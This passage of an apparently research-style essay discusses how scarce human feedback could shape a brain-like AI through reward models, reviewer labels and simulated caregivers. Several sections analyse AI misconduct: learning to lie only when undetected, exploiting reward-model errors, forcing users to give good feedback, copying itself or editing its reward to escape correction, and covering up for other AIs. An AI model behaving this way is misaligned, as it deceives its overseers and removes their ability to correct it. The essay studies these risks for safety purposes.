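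*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection had little or no advantage over random selection in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The selection rule it tested also made each cycle take about 20 times as long. Active selection helped most when training was unstable. Training a 2-billion-parameter model to be harmless did not lower its scores on general ability tests when labels were actively selected. When labels were randomly selected, its scores fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one of the judges, though the runs varied enormously.

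Oh and colleagues updated the model frequently under both rules, so their comparison isolates the effect of selection. DeepMind's tenfold gain came from selection and frequent updates together. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which started from the language model's uncertainty about what to write and did not use disagreement among reward models. On this evidence, a planner can rely more on frequent updates than on clever selection.

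Selecting by uncertainty also misses confident mistakes, like the CoinRun agent's. If a reward model confidently scores flattery as kindness, examples of flattery won't be selected for labeling. Labeling a random sample is the best protection against this, provided the mistake is common.

Disputed cases are another option. DeepMind's system compares predictions from 100 networks. If they all predict an even chance, there is no disagreement, and the system doesn't request a label. It requests one when the networks give high probabilities to different answers, because a label can then show which networks are wrong. Reviewers, however, may disagree because they have different values. More labels won't settle that, so the staff will have to talk it over. Getting three opinions on every episode would also cut the number of episodes from 24,000 to 8,000. Searching for disagreement won't reveal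 a deception that fools everyone.

The choice of episodes can also determine when a batch should end. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes a learner that collects pairs of episodes until they have increased its information by a set proportion. It then asks people to compare the most informative pairs, and they can all answer at the same time. The number of batches grows only with log T. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, with a program supplying the preferences, this method performed best of the three versions tested and asked far fewer questions. The paper also cites a proof that, in the worst case, the number of questions must still grow in proportion to T.

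Under a rule like this, reviews would come often while the learner was meeting new people and problems, and less often while its life was routine. That seems better than a fixed 19-day interval, as long as staff also set a maximum gap between reviews. As a first guess, they might use a third of the labels on random episodes and the rest on episodes that are uncertain, disputed or important.

### How much people can really review

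A label is useful only if the reviewer has looked properly, which people under pressure tend to stop doing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

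The company reached its target after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

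The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. The AI reviewers may have caught the important faults, or much of the human review may have been unnecessary. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses problems that build up slowly, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. A learner's faults may also build up slowly, and its staff lack even a measure comparable to the share of undone changes.

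This strain came from a threefold increase spread over many months, at a company that was enthusiastic about AI. The learner's 24,000 labels would take 50 eight-hour shifts at 480 judgements per shift, and reviewers working at that pace could easily start approving by default. Many episodes also need context. To tell whether the learner broke a promise, for example, a reviewer has to know what it promised, perhaps months earlier. If this raises the average time per judgement to five minutes, the same 400 hours will produce only 4,800 labels.

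He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, to decide in advance what can go through without human review, and to track what people no longer look at. The learner's staff could also slip in episodes with known faults and count how many each reviewer catches. If someone catches fewer towards the end of a shift, shortening the shift would be better, even if it means fewer labels.

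## Training a reward model to stand in for human judgement

The 24,000 labels cover only a tiny part of the learner's life. Staff can use them to train a reward model that predicts how people would have judged the rest.

Byrnes has considered a more direct method, in which people replace the steering subsystem and assign the rewards themselves. A mind running at human speed might have ten thoughts a second, each needing a reward and perhaps dozens of other signals, so nobody could keep up. Nobody could read the thoughts either, because they would be patterns of activity in a huge network full of concepts the learner had invented. Byrnes compares this to judging Magnus Carlsen's chess from a list of the connections in Carlsen's brain. Software might summarise each thought as scores for traits such as honesty, but a program could then assign the reward as well as a person could, because everyone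 already knows that honesty is good.

People can judge actions, and a model trained on their judgements can work at the learner's speed. Language model developers already do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Byrnes thinks it would fail for a brain-like AGI, for reasons other than speed.

### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a reviewer compares two versions of the same moment, A and B, and says which was better. The reward model gives each version a score, r. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into the probability that the reviewer will prefer A:

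P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1, 2 or 3 gives 73%, 88% or 95%.

A program fits the model by adjusting it to make the reviewers' actual choices as probable as possible. Formally, it maximises the sum, over all labels, of the logarithm of P(chosen preferred to rejected). Each label pushes the chosen version's score up and the other's down, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. If the model gave a choice a 95% probability, that choice hardly changes the scores, while the opposite choice would push them 19 times as hard. The score of a longer episode is usually the sum of the scores of its moments, so the model has to learn from many episodes which moments made the difference.

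Once trained, the reward model can score everything the learner does, and a learning algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a brain-like AGI, the score would be another source of reward in the steering subsystem, alongside the innate drives.

In the formula, a large gap between two scores means that people agree on which answer is better, not that the choice is important. If reviewers always prefer a polite answer to a curt one, and always prefer a kept promise to a betrayal, those comparisons don't train the model to make the second gap larger. To show that the betrayal is worse than the curt answer, reviewers would have to compare the two directly.

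Comparing situations raises a similar problem. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, point out that adding the same amount to every score in a situation changes none of the predictions. This is harmless for a chatbot, which can't choose its prompts, but the learner can choose how it spends its time. If staff only compare two versions of the same moment, their labels can't establish whether an hour comforting a friend is better than an hour winning at cards. The model will still score both hours, and the learner may drift towards whichever happens to score higher. Staff should therefore also compare some episodes from different situations.

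### How far each label has to stretch

At ten thoughts a second, the learner has 6.3 billion thoughts, and each label has to stand for about 260,000 of them. One reviewer who spent a minute judging each thought, without a break, would need 12,000 years.

The ratio looks better if each label covers a whole minute of the learner's life, because about one minute in 440 is then labelled. But the model has to divide the credit from each label among 600 thoughts.

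*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in 2017 by Paul Christiano and five co-authors, made this way of stretching human judgement prominent. People watched pairs of clips a second or two long and picked the better one. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make. On Atari video games, the team used 5,500 human labels for 50 million steps of play, or one label for about 9,000 steps. In the running example, each label has to stretch 29 times as far, and the behaviour being judged is honesty and kindness rather than video game play.

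David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, hope to get even more training out of a given amount of human feedback. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect AI systems to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more, or 1,000 for each human proof. However, a proof checker could mark every new proof without error, and no such checker exists for judging whether an AI's behaviour is kind.

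Silver and Sutton also object that human raters usually judge a plan before anyone has tried it. Such raters can't reward a plan that is better than it looks, which limits what the AI can discover. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happens after the plan is tried. If a user asked for help getting fit, for example, a neural network would build a reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The AI would learn from that reward, and the user's feedback would only adjust how the network combined the signals.

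Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan for controlling it wouldn't work. An AI rewarded for a user's step count could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise on pain of death. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the AI could force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes imagines the adjustable part of the plan as a choice among rewards that combine a hundred signals. He calls the whole set a snake pit, and argues that a clever way of choosing among the combinations doesn't help if they all lead to dangerous behaviour.

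Silver said in an interview that an AI that paid attention to human distress would change course as soon as it began to cause any. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. They and Byrnes disagree largely about whether correction would come in time. Byrnes points out that an AI could put itself beyond correction before anyone objected, for example by copying itself to other computers or editing its own reward. He argues from examples and does not prove that every possible combination is bad, and he admits that he is guessing at the details of a vague proposal.

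In an accelerated upbringing, staff can rewind the simulation, but because the learner develops faster than real time, their corrections also reach it later in its life. Silver and Sutton find some reassurance in the slowness of the physical world, where a drug trial can't be rushed, but a learner in a simulation isn't slowed in this way.

### When the score rises and conduct gets worse

A reward model is always slightly wrong, and a learner trained hard to get a high score will find the errors that raise its score. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

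In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and called its scores the gold standard. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices, and trained a language model to please the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, roughly following the curve

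gold score = d × (a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the language model's behaviour has moved from where it started, and a and b depend on the reward model. On this curve, the gold score falls back to its starting value at 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more labels improved all of them, and the larger ones improved faster. The running example has 12 times that many labels, but they arrive gradually, so the learner would be 20 months old before its reward model had 2,000 to train on. Staff could avoid this delay by labelling recordings of people before the run, although the people in them won't behave much like a young AI.

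The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour. Li and Yan explain that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each action's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the action's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. They cite β values of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, the language model with which OpenAI popularised RLHF. Values this low let the policy move far from its starting behaviour. A scoring error of 0.1 would change a predicted human preference only from 50% to 52.5%, but at β = 0.02 it multiplies the odds of the wrongly favoured action over the alternative by 148.

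A stronger penalty would reduce this, but it suits a language model better than a brain-like learner. A language model starts out imitating human writing, so staying close to that start keeps it fairly sensible, whereas the learner starts with most of its brain empty and its upbringing is meant to take it a long way from there. Byrnes adds that limiting the changes in a brain-like AGI enough to prevent over-optimisation would also prevent it from learning to do much that is useful.

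Another possible protection is to use the model's own judgement only where it is likely to be right. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics without an answer key, treating each model's most common answer to a problem as correct. The models improved for a while, then quickly got worse as wrong answers became more common and training reinforced them. Performance stayed stable when the researchers removed the wrong answers from training, so the collapse came mainly from training on wrong answers rather than from having too few right ones.

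The researchers then used true answers for 20% of the problems. Their system uses the majority answer where it looks reliable, obtains the true answer where a mistake would do the most harm, and discards the remaining problems. This did consistently better than using no true answers. Which mistakes get corrected also matters. Suppose three of four attempts agree on a wrong answer. If the fourth is right, the true label reverses the reward for all four, and the gap between the true and false training signals is 4 by the researchers' measure. If the fourth is also wrong, the true label only cancels the reward, and the gap is 2. For the AI's upbringing, this suggests labelling situations in which the learner sometimes behaves well but the reward model scores other behaviour higher.

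Staff can't copy the method exactly, because they can label only about 0.2% of the learner's minutes and their labels are opinions, not answers from a key. They can still discard doubtful cases, as the method does. If the learned reward gives no score when its confidence is low, the learner will be taught less overall but will also pick up fewer false lessons.

### Situations the labels missed

Testing the reward model on new labels, and using it only if it makes very few errors, may not prevent these problems. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved that a low enough average error does guarantee good behaviour, but how low it must be depends partly on how rare the rarest actions are in the data. For any error rate above zero that a developer might accept, there are realistic sets of data on which the reward model achieves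 that rate and the learner trained with it still behaves badly. Penalties for moving away from the starting behaviour don't remove the problem in general.

This is possible because the test measures the reward model's errors on the learner's current behaviour, and training changes that behaviour. Suppose the learner does something terrible in 100 of its 10.5 million minutes, and the reward model gives all 100 the highest score. The model still scores 99.999% of minutes correctly, but the learner now has a reason to do the terrible thing all the time.

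The best answer is to keep labelling as the learner changes. If the terrible behaviour spread to 1% of the learner's minutes, a batch of 21 random episodes would have a 19% chance of including it, and four batches, covering 11 subjective weeks, would have a 57% chance. The reviewers would still have to recognise it, and continued labelling comes too late for anything the learner needs to do only once.

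New labels also have to come from the right comparisons. Li and Yan show how an apparently sensible method can waste them. Their example has three actions, one worth 1 point and two worth nothing. The method favours actions whose value is uncertain compared with a fixed standard, then asks a person to compare two of those actions. With a probability of at least 16%, it keeps comparing the two worthless actions and almost never tries the good one. If the highest possible score is ten times β, this can go on for 11,000 labels, nearly half the running example's supply.

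Always comparing against the fixed standard isn't much better, because if the standard is poor, the new action nearly always wins and the label provides little information. Li and Yan instead compare an action from the current policy with one from the policy just before it. They prove that this avoids the long delays in a simple setting with a fixed list of actions. The learner's staff could similarly put the learner and a recent snapshot of it in the same situation and ask reviewers which behaved better.

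### What people's choices leave open

Even unlimited labels would not be enough to determine what people value. If a reviewer prefers a flattering answer to an honest one, the label is the same whether the reviewer cares more about comfort than about honesty or cares about honesty but failed to notice the flattery.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that this ambiguity is very general. They describe a person as a set of values and a planner, the process that turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, which many different pairs of values and planner could produce. The person may be perfectly rational and value what they did, may have the opposite values and always choose the worst option, or may have no values and behave that way out of habit.

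Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. The three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. The sensible one, in which a person has real values and makes particular kinds of mistake, is probably more complicated because it has to describe the mistakes.

The Bradley–Terry formula avoids the ambiguity by assuming that mistakes are random and less likely when one option is much better. If a clever answer fools 60% of reviewers, the formula gives that answer the higher score, and more labels only make that ranking more certain.

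In practice, people work out what others want all the time because they share assumptions about how people go wrong, such as that tired people are careless and that flattery works. Developers can build in some of these assumptions. Staff could label an episode once from what the learner's companions saw and again after reading the full record, then train the model only on the second label. This assumes that better-informed judgements are closer to what people value, which is reasonable but can't be verified from the labels alone. Innate drives modelled on human ones might supply other assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof therefore doesn't rule out learning values from people, but it does mean that somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake.

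### Learning not to get caught

Byrnes's main objection would apply even if every reviewer had perfect values. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on what can be observed from outside, such as the AI's actions or the state of the world. A reward model trained on labelled records is behaviourist, and so are nearly all the rewards in current AI research. Such a reward can punish an AI for lying only if the lie is detected.

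Suppose a reward model detects 95% of a learner's lies, and the learner gains 1 point for each undetected lie and loses 10 for each detected one. A learner that lied at random would lose about 9.5 points per lie on average, so it would do better to be honest. But a learner that could tell which lies would go undetected would do best by telling only those. Better labels might raise detection to 99%, which would leave fewer lies that gain points, but the learner would still score highest by telling them.

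For this reason, Byrnes doesn't expect more labels of the same kind to help. An AI that can fool a person can also fool a model trained on that person's labels. The model may be even easier to fool, because such models often give strange scores to things unlike their training data. Developers could penalise anything unfamiliar, but that would also discourage the AI from having new ideas.

They could also set traps and punish the learner for falling into them. Byrnes compares this to guards catching and punishing a prisoner for several escape attempts. The punishments teach the prisoner which escapes fail. They don't create a dislike of freedom that would keep the prisoner in the cell if a riot later left the gate open and the guards gone. Byrnes recommends using traps to check an AI's motives, but not as the main way of shaping them.

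Christiano hopes to rely on reward models that get smarter along with the AI they train. Byrnes grants that AI assistants could catch more misconduct and keep a learner from going as far wrong. But they would still miss some, so the learner would still come to want to avoid getting caught. The assistants would also need good motives. Byrnes has considered a series of AIs, each steering a slightly more capable one, but someone would first have to make the least capable AI safe by some other method.

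Today's language models are the obvious counterexample, since developers train them with RLHF and they don't seem to be plotting to seize power. Byrnes replies that most of their abilities come from imitating human text, and that RLHF is a weak kind of learning that mainly adjusts their manner. A brain-like AGI would get its abilities from a much more powerful kind of learning, which can find unexpected ways to earn reward on the first try. He notes that language models trained heavily on tasks with checkable answers have often lied and cheated.

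Byrnes himself says the argument isn't conclusive. Learning algorithms don't always find the strategy that earns the most reward, and a learner might settle into honest habits before it becomes good at lying. Children, too, get punished only when somebody catches them, and many grow up honest. Byrnes thinks this is because their brains don't rely on behaviourist rewards alone.

In the running example, his objection means that the 400 hours of batched review teach skills and manners better than they teach honesty. Someone might reasonably doubt that deception is inevitable, but the labels alone don't support that doubt, because a learner that never lies and one that lies only when it won't be caught produce the same records.

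### Rewarding thoughts instead of actions

Byrnes's alternative is a reward that depends partly on what the learner is thinking. He believes human social drives work this way, with the steering subsystem using the Thought Assessors as a crude form of mind-reading.

*Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of a spider. The brain has an innate circuit that makes the sight of one unpleasant. If that were the only penalty, a person would soon learn to escape it by closing their eyes. But a Thought Assessor also reacts to the thought of a hidden spider, and the steering subsystem treats the assessor's prediction as a real penalty.

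The same mechanism could make a secret betrayal unpleasant. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to give his spouse a bubble tea if he destroys a planet of happy aliens, and promises that nobody will ever know. He would refuse, because just thinking about the victims would feel terrible. A learner with only a behaviourist reward would lose no reward by accepting.

If this worked, it would ease the shortage of human time more than any number of labels could. Byrnes guesses that some people imagine how they look to others 10,000 times a day and get a little reward or discomfort each time. At that rate, the 24,000 labels would equal two or three days of feedback. This feedback comes from inside the person's own head, so it would speed up along with the learner.

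Nobody knows how to build such a reward model. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes says that the approach wouldn't solve every problem and may not be viable, though he doesn't think it is obviously doomed. He also points out that human social drives lead to kindness less reliably in practice than they seem to in theory. A similar drive might make an AI care about other AIs and not about people.

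Reading the learner's thoughts can fail in the same way as watching its actions. Suppose programmers connect a lie detector inside the learner's network to its reward. If the learner knows two ways of deceiving people and the detector recognises only one, the reward will favour the other. The learner also keeps inventing new concepts, so a detector that works when the learner is five may not recognise how it thinks about deception at fifteen.

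Another difficulty is deciding how closely the learner's desires should follow its reward. Byrnes calls fitting the desires to the reward "sculpting". With too much sculpting, the learner discovers and exploits every flaw in the reward, while with too little, its desires depend on accidents of its early life and may extend to new situations in ways nobody intended. People often protect a desire from their own reward system, for example by refusing to try an addictive drug that they know they would enjoy. A learner might protect its values in the same way, whether they are good or bad. Byrnes doubts that stopping the sculpting after a fixed time would work, and has no general solution.

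Staff could still use labels to train a detector of deception on the learner's internal activity instead of on the visible record. They would put the learner in situations where they knew what it believed, then label its behaviour as honest or deceptive. A few thousand of these labels might be more useful than the same number of ordinary comparisons, but nobody has shown that the detector would keep working once the learner's reward depended on it.

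### Using a learned reward during the run

A learned reward is safest when it is one influence among several and covers conduct that people can see and judge well, but staff still have to keep it up to date. When Christiano's team trained a reward model for Pong only on labels collected at the start of training, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. In the running example, the reward model can train on the new labels from every batch. Its input should also include the learner's age in each episode, since behaviour that is fine for a three-year-old may not be for a fifteen-year-old.

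Disagreement among several versions of the model reliably indicates its uncertainty only if the versions have different weaknesses. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it, because all the models in a group shared some errors. The groups did better when their models had differed from the start of training rather than only in the final stage. The 100 small networks in DeepMind's system all take their input from the same large network, so none of them can react to anything it doesn't represent.

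The most important test compares the reward model with fresh labels before the model trains on them. If the learner's score keeps rising while the model's agreement with reviewers falls, the learner is probably exploiting the model's mistakes. Only randomly chosen episodes give a fair measure, because the difficulty of selected ones changes from batch to batch. If a third of the labels are random, each batch provides about 21. When true agreement is 80%, chance alone moves the result for 21 labels by about nine percentage points, so one bad batch is weak evidence of a real decline. Pooling nine batches reduces this to about three points, which is enough to detect a fall to 70%, but nine batches cover almost six subjective months. At k = 1,000, those months take only about four hours to compute, so going back to an earlier snapshot would lose little time, apart from any live contact the staff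 had to repeat.

When the reward model's agreement with reviewers' new labels falls, staff should turn off the learned reward, return the learner to a snapshot from before the decline, and retrain the reward model on the new labels. Turning off the reward alone would not be enough, because the learner would keep the habits it had already formed and go on learning from its other drives. The test also depends on reviewers being able to see what is wrong. If the learner has fooled them too, their labels will agree with the reward model and the test will miss the problem.

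## Using models of people to extend real contact

A learned reward can score what the learner did, but it can't answer a question, explain an objection or be disappointed. A model of a person can at least imitate these responses. The staff have 50 hours to talk with the learner, while a model of one of them could talk to it every day for 20 subjective years. How much this helps depends on how closely the model matches the person and how much of that person's time it takes to keep the model accurate.

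### Building the model and keeping it current

Before the run, staff would interview each caregiver, or record them dealing with children, colleagues or an early version of the learner. They could then put the transcripts in a language model's prompt and tell it to answer as that caregiver, or fine-tune the model (train it further) on the caregiver's words. During the run, the model would answer the learner at full speed. When its confidence in an answer was low, it would send the question to the real caregiver, and a program would pause the learner until the reply arrived. Staff would also pick some of the model's other exchanges at random, ask the caregiver the same questions without showing the model's answers, and update the model with the replies.

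Suppose the learner asks a million questions in 20 subjective years, or one every ten and a half subjective minutes. At a minute per question, people would need nearly 17,000 hours to answer them all. If the model forwards one question in a thousand to people, their answers take about 17 hours, most of the 20 live hours the mixed schedule holds in reserve. If it forwards one in a hundred, they take 167 hours, and the pauses make the run about three quarters longer. So the model has to answer roughly 99.9% of the questions on its own.

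### How closely the models match individuals

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) made the idea of modeling individual people well known. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each, producing transcripts that averaged about 6,500 words. A language model read each person's transcript and predicted that person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes. Its predictions were correct 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their own answers, so the model matched their original answers about 85% as often as they did.

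A revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer language model. Given both the interview and the person's answers to other surveys, the model matched the person's answers 73% of the time, while people matched their own answers 80% of the time. Given only basic facts such as age, race and politics, it matched 61% of the time, and it agreed more often with a simulation of no particular person than with the person it was simulating.

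The interviews could be much shorter. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A 24-minute interview with each caregiver might therefore provide most of the benefit of a two-hour one.

The results on behaviour are less encouraging. Participants also played five economic games in which they decided how much to share with or trust another player. However much interview or survey material the prompted models were given, they predicted a person's choices no better than guessing the group's average. Their predictions stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when incentives change. If so, a model built from interviews would teach the learner what its caregivers say about honesty, but not what they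 do when they stand to lose by being honest. Staff would do better to record caregivers in situations where something is at stake.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test of "digital twins", which were language models prompted with a particular person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the people and their twins answered the same questions. Across outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only 0.20. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, compared with 0.734 for the same language model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers.

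The two studies' results differ partly because their questions were different. Park's interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it for about four in ten. Many of Peng's questions came from newly designed studies. A learner growing up in an invented world would mostly ask its caregivers things that nobody had asked them before, so Peng's result seems the better guide. Newer language models may do better, but Peng and colleagues tried several, including Gemini 3 Pro, and performance stayed modest.

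Models can do well on average and still fail in this way. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models predicting people's personality scores often stayed close to the population's typical scores, which kept their average error low without capturing the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only a partial one. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a thought experiment. Shuffling the twins' answers among the people at random would leave the average just as accurate, but no twin's answer would then tell you anything about its own person. In the paper's reconstruction of 12 behavioural studies, twins could reproduce average effects while showing little about who differed from the average.

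If a model of a caregiver is always a bit too lenient, a few real answers are enough to measure and remove the bias by refitting. But shifting all the model's answers won't help if it can't predict which things this caregiver is strict about. Staff would then have to give it more of the caregiver's own judgements on the subjects it predicts poorly.

If the learner needs decent human values rather than Hugh's in particular, the average matters, and the twins do better by that standard. In Peng's study, their average answer missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking ten people. However, adding more twins wouldn't shrink that error, whereas asking more people would. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so a learner brought up by such models would get the impression that people agree more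 than they do.

### What learners pick up from simulated people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how training with simulated people affects an AI, which questionnaire scores don't show. They trained several versions of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a human user. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on what real people had typed in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants at once and chose the better reply at each turn.

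The assistant trained with the role-player won 51% of its comparisons with the original, untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58%. The first assistant had seemed to improve a lot in conversations with its own training partner, where its score from AI judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator, it scored only 72.9, almost ten points behind the assistant trained with that simulator.

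So an AI can get very good at dealing with a simulated person without getting any better at dealing with real people. The risk is probably greater in an upbringing than in this experiment. Training with the fine-tuned simulator mattered most for open-ended work such as creative writing and made no significant difference for mathematics or coding, and bringing someone up is very open-ended. When Suh and colleagues tested with the fine-tuned simulator, the gap between the two kinds of training also widened over conversations of at most five turns, and the learner's conversations would continue for years.

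*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On an index from 0 to 100, separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike, and tended to give all their information at once. When the service agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of complaining as a real customer would. They also rated the service more favourably than people did.

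The missing complaints may be the worst of these faults for an upbringing. Approval Reward works partly through disappointment, so if the model of Hugh rarely produced objections, the learner would learn that Hugh rarely minds what it does.

The two studies' results don't fully agree. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned on the same kind of WildChat data as Suh's successful simulator, scored only 62.0 on Zhou's index, below several ordinary chatbots. This may not mean much, because UserLM-8B is small and wasn't trained to play a customer from a script. Still, a human-likeness score seems a poor substitute for testing how the learner treats real people after training with the simulator.

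Training with simulated people sometimes works. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, a set of training environments in which simulated users need help with tasks such as planning a trip. A mid-sized model trained in them outperformed proprietary models, and tests with real people confirmed the gain. However, success at these tasks is fairly easy to define, and the survey notes that real users are often vaguer than simulated ones.

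An early attempt to teach values this way used a simulated society. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) placed 100 language-model agents on a ten-by-ten grid and gave them contentious questions. An agent drafted an answer, its neighbours rated and commented on it, and the agent revised it. The team turned these exchanges into 169,000 training examples for a smaller model. Their method, Stable Alignment, beat the alternatives they tested on six benchmarks.

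That society contained no people. Some of its agents ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained on human feedback, so the society was mostly passing on judgements that people had supplied earlier. This can still be useful, since a learner could rehearse with simulated neighbours what it had learned from a real conversation, but such rehearsal does not add to what the learner's makers have told it about their values.

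### Twenty thousand lessons nobody would have given

Suppose staff build a much better model than any of these, one whose answers differ from the real person's only 2% of the time. Over a million questions, the learner receives 20,000 lessons that the person would not have given. That is nearly as many as the 24,000 labels staff can produce in 400 hours.

How much harm this does depends on whether the errors are random. If they are, and a learner raises the same point on three occasions, most of the answers it gets will be wrong only 0.12% of the time. With five occasions, that falls to less than 0.01%.

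Now suppose that 2% of the questions are about whether to report a friend who has done something wrong. The real Hugh would say yes, but the model always answers that loyalty comes first, so asking again doesn't help. The learner gets 20,000 lessons in covering up for friends and no correct ones on the subject, and it may well learn to cover up for other AIs too. The model is 98% accurate in both cases, so its accuracy score doesn't distinguish them.

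The studies suggest that real errors would mostly be consistent. Zhou's simulators were too agreeable, Park's were too rational, and Peng's twins were more trusting than their originals. A learner that seeks favourable answers will also learn which questions produce them.

Comparing the model's answers with the real person's can reveal a consistent error, but the time this takes rises quickly as the error gets rarer. The table assumes that each comparison takes the person a minute.

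| Share of questions with a consistent error | Wrong lessons in a million | Random checks for a 95% chance of seeing one | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 149 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 598 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 499 hours |

One wrong answer doesn't show whether the error is random or consistent. To find out, staff would have to put several variations of the question to both the model and the person. They can't rely on random checks to catch rare errors, and should deliberately test the subjects where a wrong lesson would be most serious.

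### How often people have to return

The learner will change in nine and a half days, while Hugh stays almost the same. If staff fit a model to the way he talks to a four-year-old, its predictions of how he would talk to the same learner at fourteen will be guesses. Suh and colleagues point out that a simulator has to stay realistic as the AI that trains with it changes. They suggest retraining the simulator repeatedly and starting simulated conversations from the openings of real ones.

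Live contact can supply both. Under the mixed schedule, a half-hour visit comes at most every 122 subjective days, and each one provides a record of how a real person responds to the learner at its current age. The staff could refit the model after every visit and let it continue from where the conversation stopped.

Between visits, random checks would show whether the model was drifting. Telling a 2% error rate from a 5% one takes about 400 checks, which would turn up around 8 errors in the first case and 20 in the second. If staff spread 400 checks over every two subjective years, they would spend 67 hours in all, a sixth of the time set aside for batched review. But the learner asks 100,000 questions in those two years, so if the error rate rose to 5% at the start, the learner would receive 5,000 wrong lessons before the staff finished counting. Checking twice as often would halve that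 number but double the staff's hours. A sensible compromise is to check most heavily just after the learner enters a new stage of life, when the model's answers are most likely to be guesses.

### Whose approval the learner wants

Even if the models were perfect, the learner could become attached to them instead of to people. If each of the million exchanges lasts half a subjective minute, the learner spends more than 8,000 hours with models and 50 with people. A social drive that attaches to whoever is usually present would attach to the models. The grown learner might then care a great deal about approval from the model of Hugh and very little about Hugh himself. It could also run the model whenever it wanted praise, and would then not need people.

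Hiding the difference would make this worse. A capable learner will probably find out eventually that most of its conversations with Hugh were with a program, and it will then have reason to doubt what its makers tell it.

It seems better to tell the learner from the start that the model speaks for someone, as a letter or a messenger does. Byrnes's point that imagined observers can motivate people gives some hope that this would work. The staff could also make the description partly true by having Hugh read a summary of the model's conversations and mention them on his next visit. They could use the model mainly for information, such as what Hugh would think of a plan, and leave praise and disappointment to Hugh himself as far as possible. No experiment has tested whether a learner would distinguish the model from Hugh.

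### Learning to handle people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue more generally in *Thoughts on Human Models* that AI designs which model people are riskier in several ways, and that researchers should put more work into designs that don't.

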